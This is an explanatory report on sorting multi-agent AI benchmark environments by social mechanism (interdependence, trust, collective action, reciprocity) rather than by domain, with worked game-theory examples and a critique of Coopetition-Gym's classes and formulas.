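# Classifying multi-agent environments by social mechanism and reporting benchmark results by class

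## What does it mean to sort multi-agent environments by social mechanism?

Researchers study how AI systems behave towards one another by putting them in multi-agent environments, which are simulated situations where two or more agents act and each one's result depends on what the others do. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such environments with scoring rules. Benchmark designers usually group the environments by domain, meaning the setting or subject matter (a grid world, a market, a card game), and rank the tested systems by one overall score. Sorting by social mechanism instead means grouping environments that pose the same social problem, whatever their setting, and reporting results for each group.

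In this field, an agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. It can be a small neural network that has learned one game by trial and error, a language model that reads the rules in English, or a three-line script. At every step, each agent chooses an action and receives a number called its payoff. In the simplest case, the payoff is also the reward, the number an agent is trained to increase. An agent's return is the total reward it has collected by the end of a run, and most benchmark scores are returns averaged over many runs.

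In the card game Hanabi, all players win or lose together, so each does best by helping the team. In two-player poker, one player's winnings are the other's losses. Mixed-motive situations lie in between. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the agents in them as having "overlapping but not identical goals". Most dealings between people or firms are mixed-motive.

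### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest situation that shows the difficulty has two agents, A and B, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for language models, use these payoffs, with A's number first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

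All four cells follow from one rule. Both agents start with 1, and when an agent cooperates, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2. If only A cooperates, A ends with 0 and B with 3. If both cooperate, each loses 1, gains 2 and ends with 2.

If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives A 1 more either way (game theorists call such an action dominant), and B's payoffs follow the same pattern. Two agents that each maximise their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A situation like this, where individually correct choices reduce the joint total (here from 4 to 2), is called a social dilemma.

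Repetition can change which choice gives A the higher return. Suppose the two play a hundred rounds and B follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying A's previous move. If A always defects, A collects 3 once and 1 ninety-nine times, for a return of 102. If A always cooperates, A collects 200. Defecting only in the last round would bring 201, so Tewolde and colleagues use a weighted coin flip after each round to decide whether another follows, which prevents players from planning for the end. The payoff table is the same in every round, but A faces a different problem because B remembers A's last move. Classifying social problems therefore requires looking at features like memory as well as the payoff table.

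### Setting and social problem

The reasoning from those numbers would be the same whether A and B were two firms setting prices, two states deciding whether to disarm, or two programs sharing a network link. *M3-BENCH* (2026), another benchmark for language-model agents, builds on well-studied games for a related reason. Known payoffs make it easier to isolate one social skill at a time.

A domain label is a poor guide to the social problem agents face. PettingZoo, a widely used library of multi-agent environments, groups chess, Go, Hanabi and Texas Hold'em as board and card games. Hanabi is purely cooperative, while poker is purely competitive, so an average score over "card games" would be hard to interpret.

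Two market environments make a closer comparison because both are mixed-motive. They come from *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a suite of twenty environments that Pant and Yu released in May 2026. In PlatformEcosystem, one platform company deals with four developers. Each developer depends on the platform for its revenue, while the platform needs developers only as a group. If the platform takes too large a share, the developers leave, and if it takes too small a share, it cannot pay for its own infrastructure. In ReputationMarket, five traders deal with one another, and every deal updates a public score. A trader who cheats gains in the current deal but loses in later ones. Pant and Yu classify PlatformEcosystem under interdependence and ReputationMarket under trust. An agent that handles unequal dependence well may still manage its reputation poorly.

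Conversely, environments with different subject matter can share a social mechanism. On a shared pasture and in an open-source project, each member does best by leaving the restraint or the effort to others. Each herder gains the full value of one more animal, while everybody shares the damage to the grass. Each software user who doesn't contribute saves the full effort, while all users share the loss. Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, cite a study of the Apache web server in which the top 15 contributors produced over 80% of the code changes and thousands of peripheral users contributed nothing. Suppose a contributor gives up 1 unit of value to create 2, which the contributor's group of four splits equally. The contributor gets back 0.5 and is worse off by 0.5, though the group as a whole is better off by 1.

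Environments described as a "commons" can belong to different classes. Pant and Yu place GraduatedSanction, the shared-commons environment in their suite, in their reciprocity class because its rules centre on penalties that grow with repeated defection and ease when agents cooperate again. Classifying an environment requires judging which of its features matters most, and people might judge differently.

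### The four classes

In *interdependence* environments, each agent's result depends on the others to a fixed degree and in a fixed pattern, which is often lopsided. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) gives the everyday example of an app developer who cannot do without the maker of the phone's operating system, while that company would barely be affected by losing any one developer.

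In *trust* environments, each partner has a score that reflects how reliable it has been and affects later payoffs. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) describes an analyst who gathers confidential information from competing business units. The units disclose more as the analyst keeps their secrets, and a single breach can undo months of built-up trust.

In *collective-action* environments, a group produces a shared benefit that each member would rather not contribute to. Yu and Pant give the example of a software team, where everyone benefits from well-documented code but few people want to write the documentation.

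In *reciprocity* environments, agents answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) describes a phone platform that changes the interfaces that apps rely on. Developers invest in their apps if the platform gives long notice and good migration tools, but they delay updates or look at other platforms if it breaks their apps with little warning.

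The four labels differ somewhat in kind. Interdependence and collective action describe problems that people face, while trust and reciprocity are also among the ways people solve such problems. Pant and Yu, for example, introduce reciprocity to explain how cooperation lasts without binding contracts. One environment can therefore have features of several classes, and its label marks the feature that its designers emphasized.

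The word "mechanism" also has different meanings in neighbouring fields. In economics, mechanism design means writing the rules of a game from scratch, such as an auction, so that self-interested players arrive at a result the designer wants. Tewolde and colleagues use the word for something added to an existing game. They take a social dilemma and let the players repeat it, see each other's records, delegate to a mediator or sign contracts. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use it for the internal computation that produces a behaviour. In this report, a mechanism class is a group of environments. A high score in the trust class is evidence about what an agent does when its record affects its payoffs, but it doesn't show what happens inside the agent.

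### Where the scheme comes from

The four classes started in management research. In the 1990s Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularised the word "co-opetition" for firms that work together to create more value and compete over how to divide it. Samsung, for instance, supplies critical components for Apple's iPhone and sells phones that compete with it. Nalebuff and Brandenburger (1997) argued in *Co‐opetition* that the saying "Business is War", with its vocabulary of winners and losers, is often misleading.

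Vik Pant's doctoral dissertation identified five dimensions of such relationships: interdependence, complementarity (partners creating more together than the sum of what each creates alone), trustworthiness, reciprocity, and complex actors, such as a team that acts as one party. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Pant and Eric Yu, both at the University of Toronto, formalized these mathematically in four technical reports, one of which covers both interdependence and complementarity. The report on complex actors focuses on teams and free-riding, and is the source of the collective-action class.

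Coopetition-Gym turns the four reports into software, with five environments for each. The environments have two to six agents, and nine of the twenty have only two. Runs last from 40 to 200 steps. Every action is a single number, the agent's level of cooperation, so a difference in scores between two environments cannot come from one having more complicated actions. Pant and Yu fitted four of the environments to the documented histories of the Samsung–Sony joint venture in LCD panels, the Renault–Nissan alliance, the Apache project and Apple's App Store. They trained sixteen learning algorithms on the suite and compared them with untrained strategies, including tit-for-tat, random play and calculated equilibria.

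The classes come from a theory of business relationships that predates all the scores, which guards against drawing the groups to fit the results. But distinctions that matter to firms may not affect learning algorithms at all.

### Two ways of training

All sixteen algorithms use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. When several agents train at once, the designer has to decide what information each agent can see.

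Seven of the sixteen use independent learning, in which each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards. Each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, which is a problem because they keep changing as they learn.

The remaining nine use centralised training. During training, an evaluator, usually called a critic, uses information from all the agents to judge what each of them did. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using only its own observations. In PlatformEcosystem, for example, a developer that learns independently has only its own experience to learn from when its revenue falls. A critic would also have seen what the platform and the other three developers observed, so it could tell the developer's own mistake from a change in the others' behaviour.

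Pant and Yu report a consensus that centralised training brings modest but reliable gains on purely cooperative benchmarks. It is less obvious whether those gains hold when agents' interests also conflict, and in those cases the choice between one ranking and four begins to matter.

### The case for reporting by class

Pant and Yu argue that naming a single winner for a benchmark that contains several kinds of social problem hides part of the result. Suppose centralised training did better in two classes and independent learning did better in the other two. An overall average would show a tie or a slight lead for one of them, and someone choosing an algorithm for a task that depends on trust could easily pick the worse one for that task.

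That still has to be tested. It holds only if results differ more between classes than among environments in the same class, and by more than chance variation between training runs can explain. Otherwise, splitting twenty environments into four groups of five only replaces one ranking with four noisier ones. Even a real difference between classes could have a cause other than the social problem. In Coopetition-Gym, all the collective-action environments have between four and six agents, while four of the five trust environments have two, so an algorithm that copes badly with larger groups would appear to be weak at collective action.

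## How are such classifications built?

Existing rules for sorting environments by social problem use the order of the payoffs, their sizes, the conditions that keep cooperation going, the distinctions of an established research field, or the direction in which play moves. Different rules often put the same game in different classes.

### The order of the payoffs

The simplest rule applies to games with two players and two actions each. Researchers record how each player ranks the four possible outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and ignore how much better one outcome is than the next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player ranks defecting against a cooperator at 4, mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 2 and cooperating with a defector at 1.

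*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) counts the games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables. Many of these differ only in the order in which the actions are listed, and removing those duplicates leaves 144 games. Counting games as the same when the players have merely swapped places leaves 78, which is more than half of 144 because 12 of the games look the same from both sides. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published this classification in 1966.

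David Robinson and David Goforth later arranged the 144 games in a 12-by-12 grid so that neighbouring games have similar properties. Their basic step from one game to another is a swap, which *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023) defines as exchanging two adjacent ranks in one player's payoffs. Swapping ranks 3 and 4 for both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes mutual cooperation the best outcome for both. This turns the game into a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If ranks 1 and 2 are swapped instead, mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both, and the game becomes Chicken, named after drivers who race towards each other until one swerves.

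*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on all 144 types. Each model reads a game and must list every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one is mutual defection. The benchmark groups the games by whether they have no equilibrium, one or two. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly tied overall, with 80.4% and 79.7% correct. But GPT-4o solved only 34.7% of the games with no equilibrium, against 86.1% for Claude, while on games with two, GPT-4o led by 54.2% to 18.1%. The scores imply that 108 of the 144 types have exactly one equilibrium, and both models got about 90% of those right, which explains the tie. Both models are now old, and Qwen3-32B has already scored almost 99% on the same games.

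Grouping games by their number of equilibria shows how hard they are to solve but reveals little about the social problem in each game. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma is in the one-equilibrium group along with games where each player's best choice leads to the best outcome for everyone.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five stories for every game, on subjects such as business, law and transport, keeping the payoffs in the same order. With these stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on games with no equilibrium fell to less than a quarter of its accuracy with bare numbers. Environments that pose formally the same problem can therefore produce very different scores, at least for weaker models, and reporting results only by class would hide the reason.

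The count of 78 also depends on choices about which differences matter. It excludes every game in which a player is indifferent between two outcomes. Including those games raises the count to 726, according to Marris and colleagues. They prefer a set of 15 classes, based on each player's best response to each action of the other.

### Fear and greed

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) compared four payoffs to decide whether a game is a social dilemma. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed or fear. Greed is present if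 T > R, which means that exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating too. Fear is present if P > S, which means that a player who expects defection does better by defecting as well.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so players have both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) as motives to defect. A game with only the greed motive is Chicken, and one with only the fear motive is a Stag Hunt.

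The condition on 2R depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If T were 10 and the other three payoffs stayed the same, the ranking would still be that of a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in repeated play, two agents who took turns exploiting each other would each average 5 per round, compared with 2 from steady cooperation.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the comparisons to players with different payoffs by requiring each inequality to hold for both. The Trust Game in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark shows what this can miss. An investor decides whether to invest, and a partner decides whether to share the returns. With the investor's payoff first, the results are:

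| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor does not invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The investor's only motive is fear, since investing is better if the partner shares (10 against 6) and worse if the partner doesn't (0 against 4). The partner has both motives, greed and fear, and does better by keeping the returns whether or not the investor invests. Because only fear holds for both players, the game would get the label "fear", although the investor is afraid of the partner's greed.

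For larger groups, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the average returns of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Fear means that defectors earn more when few others cooperate, and greed means that they earn more when many do. In a group of four where contributing costs 1 unit and returns 0.5 to every member, defecting earns a member 0.5 more than contributing, however many others contribute, so both motives are present. The definitions must work without anyone inspecting each environment, because the software draws hidden rules from tens of millions of possible sets.

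These comparisons assume that agents have an action called "cooperate". But in many simulated worlds, agents walk around and pick things up, and cooperation is a pattern in hundreds of small moves. Leibo and colleagues call such a world a sequential social dilemma if the long-run returns of cooperative and uncooperative agents pass the same test. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Agents trained where apples were plentiful rarely fired, while those trained where apples were scarce fired often. The researchers counted the peaceful agents as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors, matched them against each other, and used their returns as R, S, T and P.

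Gathering and Wolfpack were both classified as Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both earn a reward if both are close by at the capture. Leibo and colleagues nevertheless found that the same change to an experiment could encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other. The labels are also less certain than the arithmetic makes them look, because a researcher has to decide how much aggression counts as defection. Pant and Yu instead describe Wolfpack as a Stag Hunt extended over time.

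### Own-choice, partner and joint effects

Interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out in 1959 and 1978, makes fuller use of payoff sizes. It splits a player's four payoffs into three effects, each a difference between two averages.

- The own-choice effect is the player's average payoff when it cooperates minus its average when it defects: (R + S)/2 − (T + P)/2.
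- The partner effect is the player's average when the partner cooperates minus its average when the partner defects: (R + T)/2 − (S + P)/2.
- The joint effect is the player's average when both make the same choice minus its average when they make different choices: (R + P)/2 − (S + T)/2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, a player averages 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so the own-choice effect is −1. The player averages 2.5 when the partner cooperates and 0.5 when the partner defects, so the partner effect is +2. The player averages 1.5 whether or not the two choices match, so the joint effect is 0. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) works through a Prisoner's Dilemma whose effects have magnitudes of 20, 40 and 0, the same pattern on a larger scale.

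The table below adds a Stag Hunt in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and two games from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Own-choice effect | Partner effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 0, 3, 1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt with a safe hare | 4, 0, 3, 3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Leibo and colleagues' Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
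| Leibo and colleagues' Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 0 | +3 | −1 |

Only the joint effect differs between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt below it. The own-choice effect plus the joint effect equals R − T, the gain from cooperating with a cooperator, and greed is present when this sum is negative. The own-choice effect minus the joint effect equals S − P, the gain from cooperating with a defector, and fear is present when this difference is negative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sum and difference are both −1, so a player should defect whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt with a safe hare, the sum is +1 and the difference is −3, so a player should cooperate if it is confident enough that the partner will. The decomposition therefore includes the fear and greed test and also shows how strong each motive is.

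The partner effect doesn't change what a selfish player should do in a single round, since the player can't control it, but it does determine whether there is a social problem. Without it, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be the best outcome for both players. The 15 classes that Marris and colleagues favour ignore the partner effect, which is a serious drawback. They treat games as equivalent when players have the same reasons to switch actions, so a Prisoner's Dilemma can share a class with a game that contains no dilemma.

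*Exploring the Geography of the Outcome Patterns* (2009), a chapter of *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* by Kelley, Harry Reis and four colleagues, explains that these components are enough to construct every two-by-two pattern. Each payoff equals the average payoff plus or minus half of each effect. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that gives 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 2.

An experimenter can also change one effect and leave the others alone. Wildschut and Insko did so with 398 students, each of whom made a single choice. In one version, the powerful player could change the weaker player's payoff by 40, but the weaker player could change the powerful player's by only 20. Both had the same control over their own payoffs. In another version, the powerful player had twice as much control over its own payoff, and both had equal influence on each other. The powerful players competed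 more in both versions. A benchmark designer could use the same technique to test whether unequal dependence changes how an AI agent behaves.

But a table of four outcomes can't represent memory or missing information. Reis (2008), in *Reinvigorating the Concept of Situation in Social Psychology*, lists the six dimensions that the *Atlas* uses to describe about twenty common situations. Four concern the payoffs: how much people depend on each other, whether one depends more than the other, whether their interests agree, and whether they have to coordinate. The other two are whether the interaction continues over time and how much the people know.

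People may not notice all six dimensions of the situations they face. *Fostering Attachment Security* reports that five of them match how people perceive everyday interactions. The exception is coordination, which the joint effect measures. A mathematically exact distinction can still make little difference to behaviour.

### Conditions that keep cooperation going

Biologists have classified the arrangements that let helping survive. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), Martin Nowak considered an act that costs the helper c and gives someone else a benefit b. In a well-mixed population, natural selection favours individuals who accept help and never give it. Nowak described five arrangements that can reverse this, each of which requires a minimum ratio of benefit to cost. The last column applies these requirements to Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, where b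 = 2 and c = 1.

| Arrangement | Condition | Requirement when b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: individuals help relatives, with relatedness r | b/c > 1/r | r above 0.5 |
| Direct reciprocity: the same two meet again with probability w | b/c > 1/w | w above 0.5 |
| Indirect reciprocity: one knows the other's reputation with probability q | b/c > 1/q | q above 0.5 |
| Network reciprocity: each individual interacts only with k neighbours | b/c > k | k below 2 |
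| Group selection: m groups of at most n members compete | b/c > 1 + n/m | n smaller than m |

The table's condition for direct reciprocity comes from comparing what a player gains by cooperating or defecting against tit-for-tat. If another round follows with probability w, a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each gain b − c per round, for an average total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gains b in the first round and nothing afterward. A player therefore gains more by cooperating if bw > c. Tewolde and colleagues set w at 0.8, which gives five rounds on average, so each player in a cooperating pair gains 5 and a defector gains 2.

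The other conditions also come from simplified models, and some are hard to meet. If the benefit is twice the cost, network reciprocity would fail even on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours.

This approach is useful because each class comes with a number that a designer can raise or lower. But the list of classes isn't complete. Leibo and colleagues cite research on norm enforcement and emotions as other ways to stabilise cooperation, and Tewolde and colleagues test mediators and contracts. The classes also overlap, since a shop with regular customers and public reviews relies on both direct and indirect reciprocity. And the conditions only cover cases where helping lowers the helper's own payoff, which leaves out the Stag Hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator gives the highest payoff.

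### The distinctions of a research field

Pant and Yu tie their four classes to five of the most-studied distinctions in research on coopetition:

- whether cooperation and competition are opposite ends of one scale or two separate scales;
- whether a study follows how a relationship develops or examines its structure, such as who has more bargaining power;
- whether two parties are involved or a network;
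- whether the parties deal with each other directly or through third parties, reputation or shared institutions;
- whether they act at the same moment or in turn.

Pant and Yu connect each class to one of these distinctions. Interdependence concerns the structure of a relationship, and trust concerns how it develops. Collective action extends the theory from pairs to networks, and reciprocity covers timing. The labels are therefore meaningful to people who study alliances and supply chains, unlike a label such as "one equilibrium".

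The connection is much looser than a payoff calculation, though. Five two-way distinctions allow 32 combinations, and no step in the argument reduces them to these four classes. The distinctions also cut across the classes. The reciprocity class contains two-agent environments as well as groups of three, four and six, and reputation plays a role in three of the four classes. All twenty environments put cooperation and competition on one scale, so the choice between one scale and two doesn't separate any of them. The software can run the environments with simultaneous moves or with turns, so timing isn't a fixed property. Another team could start from the same literature and reasonably arrive at different groups.

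### The direction of play

A computer can also do the grouping. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei et al., 2020) does this with response graphs. A response graph has a point for every combination of choices and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all arrows lead towards mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt with a safe hare, they lead to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, where play stops. In Chicken, they lead to the two outcomes where one player gives way. The computer measures features of each graph and puts games with similar graphs near each other.

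For a game too large to write out, researchers can have trained agents play one another and use the results as payoffs. The classification then reflects observed behaviour, which none of the other methods requires. Omidshafiei and colleagues compared their groups of two-by-two games with a taxonomy by Bryan Bruns, which he based on 12 payoff patterns and players' payoffs at equilibrium. Their method showed differences between games that Bruns had grouped together.

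But the arrows alone can't identify a social dilemma. In a game where cooperating is the better choice for each player and also best for both, all arrows lead to mutual cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma graph has the same shape, with all arrows leading to mutual defection, and only the payoffs show that this outcome is worse for both players than cooperating. The groups are also unlabelled, so someone has to look at the members and decide what they have in common. If the payoffs come from trained agents, new agents can change the map. And if a researcher forms groups from some agents' behaviour and then reports that those agents behave differently across groups, the researcher has partly assumed the result.

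Psychologists have faced similar trade-offs. In 1976, Joseph Forgas asked 48 adults and students to list their social interactions over a day, then had other people sort the common ones by similarity. He found three underlying dimensions: how intimate the interaction was, how confident people felt about how to behave, and how pleasant it was. Reis considers such surveys an important first step but finds taxonomies without theory unsatisfying. He prefers to start from the objective features of a situation, because otherwise a person's interpretation of the situation becomes part of what is supposed to explain their behaviour. Likewise, if a benchmark is meant to show how AI agents respond to a social problem, the definition of the problem shouldn't depend on their responses.

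### Problems and remedies

The four classes of Coopetition-Gym include both problems, like those that payoff-based methods classify, and remedies, like those in Nowak's rules. Interdependence and collective action are problems, while reciprocity and trust are mostly remedies. An agent that answers defection with defection gives its partner a reason to cooperate, and so does a trust score that makes past behaviour affect later payoffs.

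Pant and Yu's own theory suggests this division. They call interdependence and collective action structural, and trust and reciprocity processual, meaning that the latter two describe how a relationship unfolds. A structure and a process can occur together. A software team whose members remember who did the work last month handles a collective-action problem through reciprocity, so it fits two classes equally well. It also fits a third if it keeps a reliability score for each member.

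The same mixture occurs within a single class. TeamProduction and LoyaltyTeam are both collective-action environments with four agents and 100 steps. Pant and Yu describe TeamProduction as the baseline for free-riding, while LoyaltyTeam adds loyalty, which raises cooperation above the level that self-interest would predict. The class also contains a public-goods game with punishment. An average over the class therefore combines results on the basic collective-action problem with results on versions that add loyalty or punishment, and an algorithm could score well by responding to those additions even if it does poorly on the basic problem.

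Some remedies change which problem an environment contains. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 2. The defector then ends with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. This removes the dilemma, because the own-choice effect rises from −1 to +1 and the partner effect falls from +2 to 0. Repetition works through the players' memory and leaves the payoff table unchanged. A classification by payoffs would therefore capture the contract but not the repetition. A classification by remedies would capture both but wouldn't show which problem they address.

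The four classes still have some use. Reis describes situations as opportunities for particular kinds of behaviour. For instance, nobody can show trust towards someone they completely control. The trust class groups environments in which agents can show trustworthiness and affect the outcome by doing so, and that is worth reporting. But if an algorithm scores lower in this class than in the collective-action class, the cause might be the trust score, the underlying payoffs, or both.

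### Crossing games with mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating problem and remedy as separate variables. Their benchmark has four games. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, there is a three-player public-goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the one who names the lower price earns more. Tewolde and colleagues combine every game with each of the following cooperation mechanisms, and also run it without any:

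- Under repetition, the same players meet again and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players get new partners every round and see those partners' recent record. A second version also includes the records of the partners' earlier partners.
- Under mediation, players can hand their decision to a third party, whose plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated.
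- Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Counting two versions of reputation and the runs without a mechanism, there are 4 × 6 = 24 combinations. In Coopetition-Gym's terms, the public-goods game is a collective-action problem, repetition is direct reciprocity, and reputation is indirect reciprocity. The two benchmarks use "trust" differently, so their results on it are not directly comparable. In Tewolde and colleagues' Trust Game, trust is the problem, because an investor risks being exploited. In Coopetition-Gym, trust is a running score that affects later payoffs, which is closer to Tewolde and colleagues' reputation mechanism.

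Because each mechanism is tested on the same games with the same models, a difference between mechanisms can't come from one of them having easier games. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that each mechanism, with reputation in its fuller version, can in theory sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't establish what agents will do. In practice, the mechanisms differed widely in how much cooperation they produced.

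The crossed design has its own limits. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the benchmark compares one or two versions of each mechanism, and that other versions could change the ranking. In the mediation and contract conditions, for example, the language models propose the mediators and contracts themselves and then vote on them, so poor proposals could make a good mechanism look weak. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Six language models made more than 50,000 decisions in total, but each match-up ran only three times. Tewolde and colleagues rely on averages over many match-ups because single ones may not be statistically reliable.

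Crossing is also easier with language models than with the reinforcement-learning agents that Pant and Yu trained. A language model can read new rules and play by them, so the same agent can face every combination. A reinforcement-learning agent usually fits one set of observations and actions, and adding a mediator or a reputation record changes both. Researchers can train the same algorithm again in each combination, but every training run takes compute, and they would then be comparing what the algorithm learned in each one. Crossing only a few environments would take less compute, and Pant and Yu nearly do this with TeamProduction and LoyaltyTeam.

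## What does each of the four classes test?

In all twenty Coopetition-Gym environments, each agent chooses how much to cooperate, from zero to its endowment, the most it can contribute in one step. A formula then turns everyone's choices into payoffs. In interdependence environments, payoffs depend only on the current choices. In the other classes, they can also depend on a record of earlier behaviour, such as a trust score, a loyalty score or a partner's last five actions. Some of the numbers Pant and Yu print for these formulas don't follow from them.

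### Interdependence

Interdependence environments test how much an agent invests in a relationship when the two sides need each other to different degrees. Pant and Yu record these needs in an interdependence matrix, a table with a number for every ordered pair of agents. The number D_ij measures how much agent i depends on agent j, from 0 if i can do without j to 1 if all of i's goals require j and no other agent could replace j.

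To calculate D_ij, an analyst lists agent i's goals and weights each by its importance. Every goal that requires agent j also gets a criticality from 0 to 1, which is higher the harder j is to replace. The analyst multiplies weight by criticality for each of these goals, adds the products and divides by the total weight of all the goals.

Pant and Yu calculate how much Samsung and Sony depended on each other in their joint venture to make LCD panels. Sony's need for manufacturing capacity has a weight of 0.5 and a criticality of 1, because only Samsung could supply panels on the required scale. Its need for production expertise has a weight of 0.4 and a criticality of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 of its goals don't involve Samsung. Sony's dependence on Samsung is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86. Samsung wanted Sony's capital, guaranteed orders and brand, so its dependence on Sony is 0.4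 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.64. If finding a second manufacturer had reduced the criticality of Samsung's capacity to 0.5, Sony's dependence would have dropped to 0.61.

The inputs are judgements, and small decisions about them can change the result. In another of Pant and Yu's examples, an app developer's dependence on a platform is 0.84, and the platform's dependence on the developer is 0.1. The 0.1 is based only on the one platform goal that involves developers, which has a weight of 0.5. If the platform's other goals made up the remaining 0.5, and the analyst counted them as in Sony's case, the figure would be 0.05.

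The agents also create value together, which Pant and Yu call synergy. They measure it with a geometric mean: for n agents, multiply all the contributions and take the nth root. Four agents who contribute 10 each produce a synergy of 10. If one of them cuts its contribution to 1, synergy falls to 5.6, and if it contributes nothing, synergy is zero whatever the other three do. The payoff formula adds each agent's share of the synergy to what it earns alone:

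payoff = endowment − investment + 20 × ln(1 + investment) + share × 0.65 × synergy

The logarithm (ln) makes the agent's private benefit grow more slowly as the agent invests more. Pant and Yu chose the constants 20 and 0.65 to fit the Samsung–Sony venture, and they estimate Samsung's share of the synergy at 0.55 and Sony's at 0.45.

Coopetition-Gym keeps payoffs separate from rewards, so a researcher can change what agents learn from without changing the rules of the environment. Pant and Yu trained every algorithm under three reward configurations:

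- Under the private reward, an agent learns from its own payoff only.
- Under the integrated reward, it learns from its own payoff plus each partner's payoff multiplied by D_ij. In trust, collective-action and reciprocity environments, this reward also includes the class's own extra term.
- Under the cooperative reward, every agent learns from the group's average payoff.

The table applies all three to Samsung and Sony, each with an endowment of 100. It shows the investments, calculated from the formula above, at which neither company could raise its reward by changing only its own choice.

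| Reward configuration | Sony invests | Samsung invests | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 22.5 | 23.3 | 296.0 |
| Integrated | 27.4 | 26.6 | 296.8 |
| Cooperative | 28.6 | 28.6 | 296.9 |

The companies invest about a quarter more under the cooperative reward than under the private one, but their combined payoff rises by only 0.3%. Two algorithms could therefore behave quite differently in such an environment and still earn nearly the same return. If the companies invested their whole endowment, their combined payoff would fall to about 250. If that is what full cooperation means, this result contradicts Pant and Yu's statement that the synergy weight of 0.65 makes full cooperation better than the equilibrium "by a wide margin", although individual environments can use other constants.

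In the printed formula, an agent's investment affects its partner's payoff only through synergy, so without synergy D_ij shouldn't influence any agent's decision. Yet Pant and Yu report an experiment where, with the synergy weight set to zero, raising D_ij from 0 to 0.9 increased investment by 52% to 57%.

The integrated reward also rests on Pant and Yu's debatable argument that an agent has a selfish reason to care about the success of a partner it needs. An agent can depend on what a partner delivers without benefiting when the partner earns more. Sony needed Samsung's panels, for example, but Samsung could have raised its profits by charging Sony more for them.

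In PartnerHoldUp, two agents have an unequal relationship, like a large buyer and a small supplier. Economists call it a hold-up when one side makes an investment that is worth little outside the relationship and the other side then demands better terms. In SynergySearch, two agents don't know at first how much they can gain by combining their efforts, so they have to experiment. An agent that handles interdependence badly might invest too little because it ignores the synergy, or give up on a partnership before finding out what it is worth. In a larger group, it might withdraw completely and eliminate the synergy for everyone.

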